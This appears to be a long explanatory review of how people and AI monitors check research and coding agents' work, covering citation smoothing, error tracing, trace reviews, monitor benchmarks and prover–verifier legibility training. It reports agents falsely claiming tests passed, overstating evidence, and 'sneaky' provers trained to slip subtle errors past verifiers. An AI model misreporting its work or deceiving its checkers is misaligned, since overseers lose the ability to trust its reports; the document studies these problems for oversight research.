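To detect smoothing, one AI model searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports a conclusion, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The software groups both sets of findings by topic. A third model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and the researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

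On the largest of four sets of questions, the share of conclusions that reached that level was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares are uncertain, because two people who scored 73 conclusions gave the same score 58% of the time, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of 3 or more. The figures also can't be compared with those of Onweller and colleagues to see whether newer models have improved, because the two studies measure different things.

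This is partly because agents cite pages they have not opened. Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on extracts in the search results. Luna's extracts had a median length of 585 characters, which is rarely enough to include a study's limitations.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the full text or only the instruction helped much less. The reports did not lose content, and the researchers observed that the main message often stayed the same without the absolute wording.

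### Where a mistake enters

Many research agents consist of several agents working together. In AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the searcher's output, and an orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which agent introduced a mistake. The method compares each agent's output with that agent's input, which is much shorter than the hundreds of pages behind the report.

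The method starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations do not support. An AI judge looks for passages in the orchestrator's input that back the sentence, and can find four kinds of fault:

- The input does not fully back the sentence, so the orchestrator made up at least part of it.
- The input backs the sentence, but only in passages that had no citation.
- The input had citations, but the orchestrator left them all out.
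- The orchestrator kept some citations and dropped others that the sentence needs.

If the judge finds none of these faults, it repeats the test on the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and keeps working back until it finds a fault or reaches an original web page. In the survey example, the orchestrator may have copied "2% of annual spending" and its link accurately from the researcher's notes. The judge would then check those notes against the searcher's summary, find that the summary had "2% of invoices", and assign the error to the researcher.

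In AI-Q, the method traced 84.7% of the faulty sentences to the orchestrator. Yet the researcher had the higher error rate when Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent, with 71% wrong against the orchestrator's 31%. Much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The search also begins with the orchestrator and stops at the first fault, so a sentence that both agents damaged counts against the orchestrator alone. On a sample of 50 sentences, the judge's verdict matched the human annotators' 76% of the time.

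About 31% of AI-Q's errors were fabrications. In the rest, the sentences agreed with the agent's input but the trail of citations was broken. These sentences may well be true, but the reader cannot check them from the report.

Claims in chatbot answers can also be hard to trace to a source. Amani and colleagues found that 30–46% of all claims were supported by the citation directly after them. Other claims had support elsewhere in the answer's citations, or in search results that the answer never cited. At least 15–20% had no support in anything the search had returned, and these scored lowest for accuracy. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. A claim without a source therefore deserves more suspicion, even though the citation next to a claim often doesn't support it.

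### What readers do with sources

Accurate citations help readers check a report only if they open the sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Although checking was their task, the students rarely used the references. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering over references with the mouse and 12% for clicking on them. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. The study was small and used the systems of July 2025, but larger experiments also found that most readers don't open most sources.

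In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to search results that matched the answer, while others got random links from other people's questions.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised participants' trust in an answer even when the links were random, though random links raised it less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had them, and hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. When participants checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

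People who checked also reported lower trust in general. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they were already doubtful. The experiment measured how much people trusted the answers but not whether that trust was justified, so it cannot show how many errors people accepted because of the citations.

In the first study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help while thinking aloud. In 11 cases they reached the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. One question was about grains of rice doubling on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had first accepted its answer found the mistake through a source. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with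 a wrong answer.

The main experiment gave 308 people hard yes-or-no style questions with prepared answers, half of which were wrong. When the answers came without an explanation, adding sources cut acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised acceptance of right ones from 67% to 73%. When the answers came with an explanation, sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by less, from 83% to 77%.

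Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to do so. Those who clicked still repeated the AI's error in 63% of their final answers when it was wrong. These conditions were favourable, because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

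The same experiment shows that people can miss errors they could spot without checking a source. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with a self-contradictory explanation, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Readers usually either missed the contradiction or accepted the answer despite it. With only three such explanations, it is uncertain how much the contradictions reduced acceptance.

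### Putting the passage in front of the reader

If readers rarely follow links, a designer can make the evidence easier to see. Onweller and colleagues point to Anthropic's Citations API, a tool for software developers that returns each reference with the exact character positions of the cited passage in the source document. An application can then show the passage beside the claim or open the document at the right place. In the survey example, the reader would see "2% of annual spending" next to "2% of invoices" and could spot the mismatch in seconds.

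Another advantage of quotations is that a simple text comparison can confirm that the quoted words occur in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often models backed clinical claims with quotations that pass this test. Claude Opus 5 did so for about 98% of its claims and Gemini 3.8 Flash for all of them. The older GPT-4.1 mini did so for between 34% and 63%, depending on how much text around the claim the researchers counted. Passing the test shows that a quotation is genuine, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

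Exact passages may also help the agents. In AI-Q, passages copied from a single page lost important context in only 3.8% of cases. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator these passages instead of the researcher's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. An instruction not to use uncited information had about the same effect. Each of these averages has a standard error of three to four points, so the true gains could be much smaller.

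The inequality p × d × L > c shows why the form of a citation matters. Suppose that 40% of the claims in a report are wrong (p) and that relying on a wrong one loses the reader 60 minutes (L). Finding the relevant passage in a long document takes 15 minutes (c) and exposes 80% of errors (d). Checking a claim then saves 0.4 × 0.8 × 60 = 19.2 minutes on average, which is more than the 15 minutes it takes. But a link can raise the reader's trust without making the report any easier to verify. If it leads the reader to believe that only 10% of the claims are wrong, the check seems to save only 4.8 minutes, and the reader skips it.

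Now suppose the report shows the cited passage itself, and comparing it with the claim takes half a minute. Even if the comparison exposes only half the errors, and the reader still believes that 10% of claims are wrong, the expected saving is 3 minutes, so the check is worth making despite the reader's misplaced trust.

This works best for errors that are visible in a single passage, such as a wrong number, date or name. It does little against smoothing, because an agent can quote a supportive passage accurately and leave out the studies that disagree. To catch that, readers also need the contrary passages, which the method of Singha Roy and colleagues already collects. When Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports using the collected evidence, the results scored at least as well on experts' grading criteria as revisions based on the full documents, although the evidence contained only a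 fifth to a tenth as much text. The test used models, not human readers, but a person short of time has even more reason to prefer a page of passages for and against a conclusion to a list of links.

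## Can people find an agent's mistakes from a record of its actions?

A citation lets a reader compare a claim with its source, but many of an agent's mistakes happen in steps that no citation covers. An agent may sort a list the wrong way, guess a number it could not find, or read only the top half of a page. To find such mistakes, the user has to look at the run, usually by reading the trace.

### What a trace contains

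Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser, has a fairly complete trace. One side of the screen shows the user's request, the agent's plan, a description of every action and a summary of each group of actions. The other side shows the live browser and screenshots taken at regular intervals. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. A final summary gives the answer. A coding agent's trace also lists the commands it ran and the files it changed.

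Such records quickly become too long to read. The 28 research runs studied in *Atlas* (2026) lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 artefacts each. Many of the steps in a typical record have no bearing on the answer, but the reader does not know in advance which ones. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled all 1,177 steps of 96 web tasks and found that a person needed only 25% of them to check the result. In the rest, the agent loaded home pages, scrolled, retried failed actions or followed searches it later gave up.

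A summary is short enough to read, but it leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing messages with logs of their actions in 5,115 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the session's actions.

The researchers also asked an AI model to infer from each message how many actions of each type the agent had taken. It scored 0.20 out of 1. The score is low partly because any short report has to omit most of the run. Even a perfect account of 4 actions out of 59 would score only about 0.13. A thin report isn't a warning sign for the reader, because the messages left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in cases where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. Some messages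 were also untrue, such as one reporting that all tests passed when the agent had searched the test files but run no tests.

### Ten wrong answers out of twelve

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people catch mistakes from traces. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

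In the first study, participants ran three tasks on Magentic-UI at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The person and the agent together still got a wrong result in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts at a question about the Seattle Aquarium. The aquarium question was how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets if they visited four times a year.

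The prices in this example are invented. Suppose a day ticket costs $40 for each of the two adults and $30 for the older child, the younger child goes free, and passes for the family cost $250. Four visits would cost 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) = $440, so the passes save $190. If the agent can't find the child's price and assumes $20, it calculates 4 × (40 + 40 + 20) = $400 and reports a saving of $150. The arithmetic is right and the answer looks plausible, but the reported saving is $40 too low because the assumed price is $10 too low for each of the four visits.

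In six of the twelve attempts, the agent estimated the child's price. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has separate prices for residents. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Ticket prices also varied from day to day. The researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else, so a stricter standard could only have increased the number of wrong answers.

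The text of a trace can be wrong. In one attempt at the pizza task, the log recorded three items in the cart while the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log. Other participants saw a reason for doubt but did not pursue it. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said "I'm just gonna trust it." Many looked mainly at the final result, or investigated only when something in it seemed unlikely. This saves time, but it won't catch plausible errors, such as a reported saving of $150 that should have been $190.

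### Three ways to summarise a run

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. In each, clicking an item opened screenshots with the relevant part highlighted.

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions, in order.
- **Citations:** a short written explanation of the answer, with links from its key phrases.
- **Requirements and assumptions:** a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be correct, and a list of choices the agent made that affect it.

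In the aquarium task, a flowchart might show "find ticket prices" leading to "calculate saving". The flowchart would look the same whether the agent had found the child's price or made it up. A checklist could have an unticked line for the child's price, and the list of assumptions could include that the family lives outside Washington.

Participants imagined that they had come back to a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was right. They could also open the full trace.

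| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist did best, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, a difference of only three verdicts between each summary and the next. Each summary was also tested on different tasks, and the checklist's may have been easier. The checklist was the slowest to use, and some participants complained that it separated the facts from the order of events in the run. Participants using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, which may partly explain why they caught more errors.

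When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A reasonable process is weak evidence of a right answer, because agents also follow sensible plans in runs that fail. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 90% of runs with a right answer and 80% of runs with a wrong one. A reasonable process then lowers the chance of a wrong answer only from 50% to 47%. An unreasonable process is more informative, since it raises the chance to 67%. Participants caught some errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step they would have taken.

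Highlighted evidence could mislead people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the screenshots showed the information that participant would have relied on. Others thought they had checked thoroughly but had not opened all the screenshots.

### Faster reviews that missed as many errors

The third study tested an interface that put the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item scrolled the trace to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

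Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread of the data:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and J is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. With a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, the 41-second difference is a medium-sized gain in speed (Hedges' g = −0.65, corrected for small sample size). The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with a very large gain and also with none.

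Participants gave 35 correct verdicts out of 48 (73%) with the ordinary trace and 37 (77%) with the new interface. The effect size (g) was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The paper's breakdown implies that the gain came from accepting more right answers, not from finding more errors. Participants wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface, but they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each.

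When participants missed an error, they were more confident in their verdict with the new interface, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 with the ordinary trace (g = 0.85). The size of this effect is very uncertain, because the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88 and each average covers only 11 verdicts, some of which must have come from the same people. Even a small effect would matter, because a confident user has less reason to look again.

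Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check parts that were easy to judge, such as the arithmetic (which would have passed in the aquarium example), and to miss errors elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with HANSEL, a tool that picks out the web pages that an agent's answer is based on. It reopens them as live pages with the agent's search terms and filters in place, so the user can correct a wrong filter. Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary list of links for another four. They had access to a step-by-step trace in both cases. On the tasks they got right, they took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Their average confidence was also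 higher with HANSEL, at 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82.

Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without. Some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were correct.

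*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers reviewing agents' work, distinguishes three kinds of oversight that help describe this pattern. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check, and effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with the defect. The new interfaces made people feel surer of their checking, but neither experiment was large enough to show that they caught more errors.

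Better displays seem to help people who have a specific question in mind. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), participants answered multiple-choice questions, such as where an error was, about ten coding traces. They were faster and more accurate with a visual display than with the agent's native log. Someone reviewing a finished run has a harder job, because nobody has told them that there is an error or what kind to look for.

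### Monitors that choose what to show

Another AI model, called a monitor, could read the whole record and point the user to the few decisions that deserve attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a test of monitors with three sets of 100 software examples.

**SpecGAP** covers decisions that the instructions don't specify. The researchers deleted about five rules from each task document but kept the code that implements them. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer specifies. In one example, the deleted rule specified how to score unanswered questions, a choice that can reverse the ranking of the tested models.

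**SilentSwap** covers departures from the instructions. The document is complete, but the researchers changed five behaviours in the code, for example by replacing a check for exact matches with one for similar meaning. The project's existing tests still pass after every change. For each change, the researchers also wrote a test that passes on the original code and fails on the altered code, which proves that the behaviour differs.

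**FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The record stops just before the objection, and the monitor has to identify the decision the user should have had a chance to confirm. In one illustration, an agent cleaning up after a session risks deleting saved data the user wanted to keep.

Long records are hard for models as well as people. FeedbackTrace records average about 54,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the longest has 327,000. On average, three monitors reading the raw records cited the right evidence in 67% of cases in the shortest third of records and 42% in the longest third.

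### How the behaviour graph is built

Sun and colleagues propose reorganising the record before the monitor reads it, in what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. An ordinary program builds the graph by fixed rules, without using an AI model:

1. It cuts the record into units of evidence. In a trace, a unit is one paragraph of the agent's messages or one tool call with its result. In code, it is typically a single statement or condition. Each unit keeps its original text and location.
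2. It groups the units into behaviours. A behaviour in a trace consists of a demand, the actions taken and the agent's response. In code, it consists of a condition, an operation and a result.
3. It groups related behaviours into scopes. A scope is one task in a trace, or one function in code.
4. It links the scopes. In a trace, a link means that one task followed another or referred back to it. In code, it means that one function calls another or supplies its data.

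For the invoice agent, the demand would be the company's request to pay what was due. The actions would include the tool calls the agent used to file six corrected copies as new charges and pay them, and the response would be its message reporting 57 payments. Seeing these side by side, a monitor could more easily notice that the agent never compared the copies with past payments. But the graph contains only what is in the record, so the monitor still has to realise that a corrected copy may repeat an old bill.

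A monitor reading a trace gets all the behaviours, sorted by task and in their original order. Code is often too long to show in full, so the program ranks the files by how closely they match the task document, and the monitor picks which to read. The monitor then gets the functions that match the document, the functions directly linked to them, and the original source code.

### What the graph improved

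The table shows scores for three of the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested, first with the original material and then with the graph. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Monitor | SpecGAP: missing rules found | SilentSwap: changed code located | SilentSwap: changes understood | FeedbackTrace: decision identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
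| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.420 → 0.505 |

The score for missing rules combines the share of the monitor's findings that match a deleted rule with the share of deleted rules that the monitor found. If a monitor reports six findings, and three of them match three of the five deleted rules, the shares are 0.5 and 0.6 and the score is 0.55. Partial matches count as half.

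The score for locating changed code measures how much the lines the monitor cites overlap with the lines that changed. The score for understanding is stricter, and a monitor earns 1 if it fully describes all five changes, 0.5 if it describes four and 0 if it describes fewer. On FeedbackTrace, a monitor earns 1 for naming the same decision, effect and question for the user as the reference answer, and 0.5 for a partial match. Two AI judges scored every measure in the table except line overlap.

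The graph helped most with finding the relevant place. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol became much better at locating the changed code but no better at understanding what had changed. Like the people in the Microsoft studies, models can miss what the evidence means even when it is in view. When the researchers analysed three monitors' failures on SpecGAP, one judge found that the relevant code had been in view in 74–81% of them. In FeedbackTrace, where the monitor receives the whole history, the evidence was in view in every failure.

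These scores also come from an easier task than real monitoring. In the prompts, models are told how many changes there are in SilentSwap and that every FeedbackTrace record contains a decision worth raising. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which half of the records contained nothing to raise. On FeedbackTrace, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the real cases with the graph, compared with 46% without it, and its false alarm rate fell from 36% to 16%. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the real cases with the graph, but also 84% of the records with nothing to raise, so its alerts did little to distinguish between them.

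The usefulness of an alert also depends on how common such decisions are. If they occur in 50 of every 1,000 sessions, then at the rates measured with the graph, GLM-5.3 would flag 27 of those 50 and 152 of the other 950. About 15% of the flagged sessions would contain such a decision, three times the rate in sessions picked at random. A user who read only the flagged sessions would need fewer checks to find each decision, but would miss the decisions in the 23 sessions that GLM-5.3 failed to flag.

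Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a set of review steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each of five research tasks once with the review and once without. In one task, Codex compared ways of training a classifier. The best candidate got 90 of 120 validation examples right, against 86 for the baseline. Without the review, Codex delivered that candidate and reported an improvement. With the review, it traced the candidate's extra training data, found that 8 of the 80 added samples were altered copies of validation examples, told the user and kept the baseline. The tasks show what a useful alert looks like, but the researchers adapted all five from known problems. The review also included written instructions on what to check, so the graph may not fully explain the difference.

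### Fitting the record to the task

Flowcharts, checklists and alerts each apply one format to many kinds of work. Wang and colleagues propose that the agent instead choose what to show based on the task and the user. For a program that processes data, the agent might write a short file on the key steps, including how it handled missing values. For a web page, it might show the page itself, so that the user can judge the design at a glance. They note that experienced programmers prefer to inspect the details of the code, while beginners rely more on explanations and results they can see.

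Other researchers suggest artefacts for particular kinds of work. For a restaurant recommendation, where no single answer is correct, Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the alternatives the agent considered. The *Atlas* interface similarly shows the research directions an agent ruled out (an average of 6 per run) or put off (22). This would help with a problem that participants raised in the Microsoft studies. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. For code, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose linking a claim such as "all tests pass" to the command that ran the tests, and flagging the claim if no such command exists.

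A bookkeeper who knows the suppliers might want to check the invoice agent with a list of payments that resemble earlier ones in supplier and amount. A programmer who maintains the agent and knows its code might be looking for the same mistake but prefer to see the rule that classified each file as a new charge or a copy.

The proposal is plausible but untested, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to evaluate such artefacts. An experiment could give bookkeepers and programmers finished runs from several kinds of task, half of them containing a known error. Each person would randomly receive the artefact designed for that task and user, one designed for a different task or user, or the ordinary trace. If the proposal is right, the artefact that helps people find the most errors should vary with the task and the user. If the same format works best in every case, there is no need to tailor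 it.

Researchers running the experiment would have to report both the share of wrong results that people catch and the share of right results they reject, because an overall accuracy figure can hide a failure to catch errors, as it did in the third Microsoft study. They would also need a much larger sample than that study, in which participants caught 54% of the wrong answers. Even if every verdict were independent, they would need about 143 verdicts on wrong answers for each design, compared with 24 in the Microsoft study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level.

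Software would also have to produce the summaries and highlights, which researchers made by hand in the second and third Microsoft studies. An automatic version will leave some things out. HANSEL, which selects its evidence automatically, missed about 14% of the pages that a person needed to check the answer.

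## Can agents be trained to produce checkable work and truthful reports?

Summaries, alerts and highlighted evidence help people inspect an agent's work. Developers can also train the agent to write solutions that are easier to check and to report truthfully on what it did. Such training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many outputs, a program or another model gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more common.

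### Correct answers that are hard to follow

For a mathematics problem, the simplest reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward does not penalize unreadable working. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it to train a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. The model's accuracy rose, but it began to include several ways of solving the problem in each solution. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, even when their answers were right.

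To measure the effect on legibility, which is how easily a less capable checker can tell whether work is correct, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when they came from the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a user most needs to notice errors.

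### How the prover–verifier game works

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The verifier stands in for a person who could not solve the problem alone but might follow a good solution.

The prover has two roles, and its instructions specify which one to play. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Training then goes through several rounds, each with the same steps:

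1. The researchers take half of the training problems and collect equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to them. In the first round, the original model writes them all.
2. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong solutions to the same problem.
3. The prover writes solutions to the other half of the problems, in a randomly chosen role, and reinforcement learning increases its reward.
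4. The new prover supplies some of the solutions for the next verifier's training, including wrong ones in the style that fooled the last verifier. Both models start the next round from their original state, so only the verifier's examples change.

A solution's reward depends on how its verifier score compares with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem, all written in the same role. If the score is at or below the average, the reward is −1. If the score is above the average, the reward is the difference between them when the solution fits the prover's role, and minus that difference when it does not. The table uses invented scores with an average of 1.

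| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 3 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, with a subtle flaw | 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct but confusing | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, with an obvious flaw | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover gets no credit for a correct but confusing solution, so it has to write one that a small model can follow. In both roles, an obvious flaw reduces the reward.

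A solution counts as correct here if its final answer is right, even if its argument is faulty, so the training gives no direct signal about whether the argument is sound.

The sneaky prover's flaws became harder to spot in later rounds. One early solution, to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade were left, rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one calculated how much two flatmates should each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, when a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so bought 4 gallons instead of 3. The remaining steps followed correctly from that error, making each flatmate's share $100 instead of $75. The invoice agent's run also had one early mistake followed by competent work.

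### What made the game work

Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the verifier from each round, and the provers generally needed more training steps to fool verifiers from later rounds. Larger verifiers were also harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no new prover succeeded within 8,000 steps against the verifier from any round after the first.

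The verifier's size also affected training. Training went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated. With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a very small verifier cannot follow any solution, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

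An apparently stricter reward worked less well. It gave the verifier's score to any solution that fitted the role and a fixed penalty to any that did not, however convincing. The helpful and sneaky solutions stayed easy to tell apart by superficial features, so a verifier can learn to recognise the sneaky style without learning to find errors. With the reward in the table, a small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did no better than chance in the last round.

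### The human study

A solution that a small model can check might still be hard for people to check. In the main human study, 75 contractors judged solutions from several stages of training, again with 45 seconds for each. Right and wrong solutions were equally common, and the contractors got no feedback. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

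As the rounds progressed, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as legible as the original model's and were correct much more often. This was surprising because the training never used human judgements of legibility.

The study covered only problems for which a prover had produced both correct and incorrect solutions. In each round, the researchers excluded about a third of the problems because their 128 sampled solutions were either all correct or all incorrect. The results therefore apply to problems that were moderately difficult for the model.

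Weaker evidence suggests that the sneaky prover's later solutions fooled more people. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy. The pilot also tested training that rewarded only a high verifier score, without assigning roles, and people's accuracy did not clearly improve.

### The legibility tax

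The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

Whether the legible model's lower accuracy is acceptable depends on how much harm an undetected error does. Suppose a reader checks 100 solutions from each model. The model trained for correctness gets 20 wrong, and the reader catches only 6 of these because the solutions are hard to follow. The more legible model gets 40 wrong, and the reader catches 32. (The numbers caught are invented.) With the legible model, the reader accepts 8 errors instead of 14 but has to redo 32 problems instead of 6. If checking takes equally long for both models, the legible model is the better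 choice only when accepting an error is more than about 4.3 times as bad as having to redo a problem, because the reader redoes 26 more problems to avoid accepting 6 errors.

The comparison may exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by training for readability. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, while the model's solutions were still readable, although they knew of no principled way to choose when. Their game also made the same text serve as both the model's working and its explanation, whereas people often solve a problem in rough notes and then write out a clean solution. They suggested training a second model to write the clean version. They warned that rewarding the working itself for readability could reduce accuracy and might encourage a model to conceal its intentions.

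### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee developed this suggestion. They first train a solver only for correct answers, then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites each of the solver's solutions for a small verifier, keeping the final answer. A sneaky version of the translator tries to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, and is given the right answer in advance so that it can avoid it.

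Their theorem concerns an idealised game in which the verifier first commits to a way of judging and the translators then respond as well as they can. An equilibrium is a state in which no player could do better by changing its behaviour. Kim and Lee prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when all of these conditions hold:

- The translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The verifier accepts every translation whose answer is right.
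- The verifier rejects every solution whose answer is wrong, however it is written.

The solver can still make mistakes under these conditions. When it does, the translator writes out the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it. This differs from the 2024 game, whose ideal outcome required the prover to be right every time.

The theorem does not show that training will reach an equilibrium. It also assumes that a perfect verifier is available, and a verifier that could solve every problem itself would meet the theorem's conditions without reading the argument. Experiments are needed to find out whether a weak checker can come close to a perfect one.

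Kim and Lee trained small open models on grade-school problems and tested them on 1,024 new ones. The solver got 57.0% right on its own and 56.9% with the translator, so the translator's rewriting barely reduced accuracy. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A prover trained in a version of the 2024 game got only 22.3% right.

That last comparison may be unfair to the older method, because the prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They observed that translations generally became shorter and better structured, but did not test whether people could check them more accurately. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a translator can avoid the tax, but the evidence that this kind of training helps human readers still comes from the 2024 study.

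Both experiments relied on problems with known answers. To train an invoice agent the same way, a developer would need many past reconciliations whose errors someone had already found. If those records treated reissued bills as new charges, the verifier would learn to accept that mistake.

### False reports of completed work

A legible solution lets a reader judge whether an answer is right, however the model reached it. The user of an agent often also needs to know what the agent did. An agent's final message may report tests it never ran, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found in a real coding session, or leave out a shortcut that makes the result worthless.

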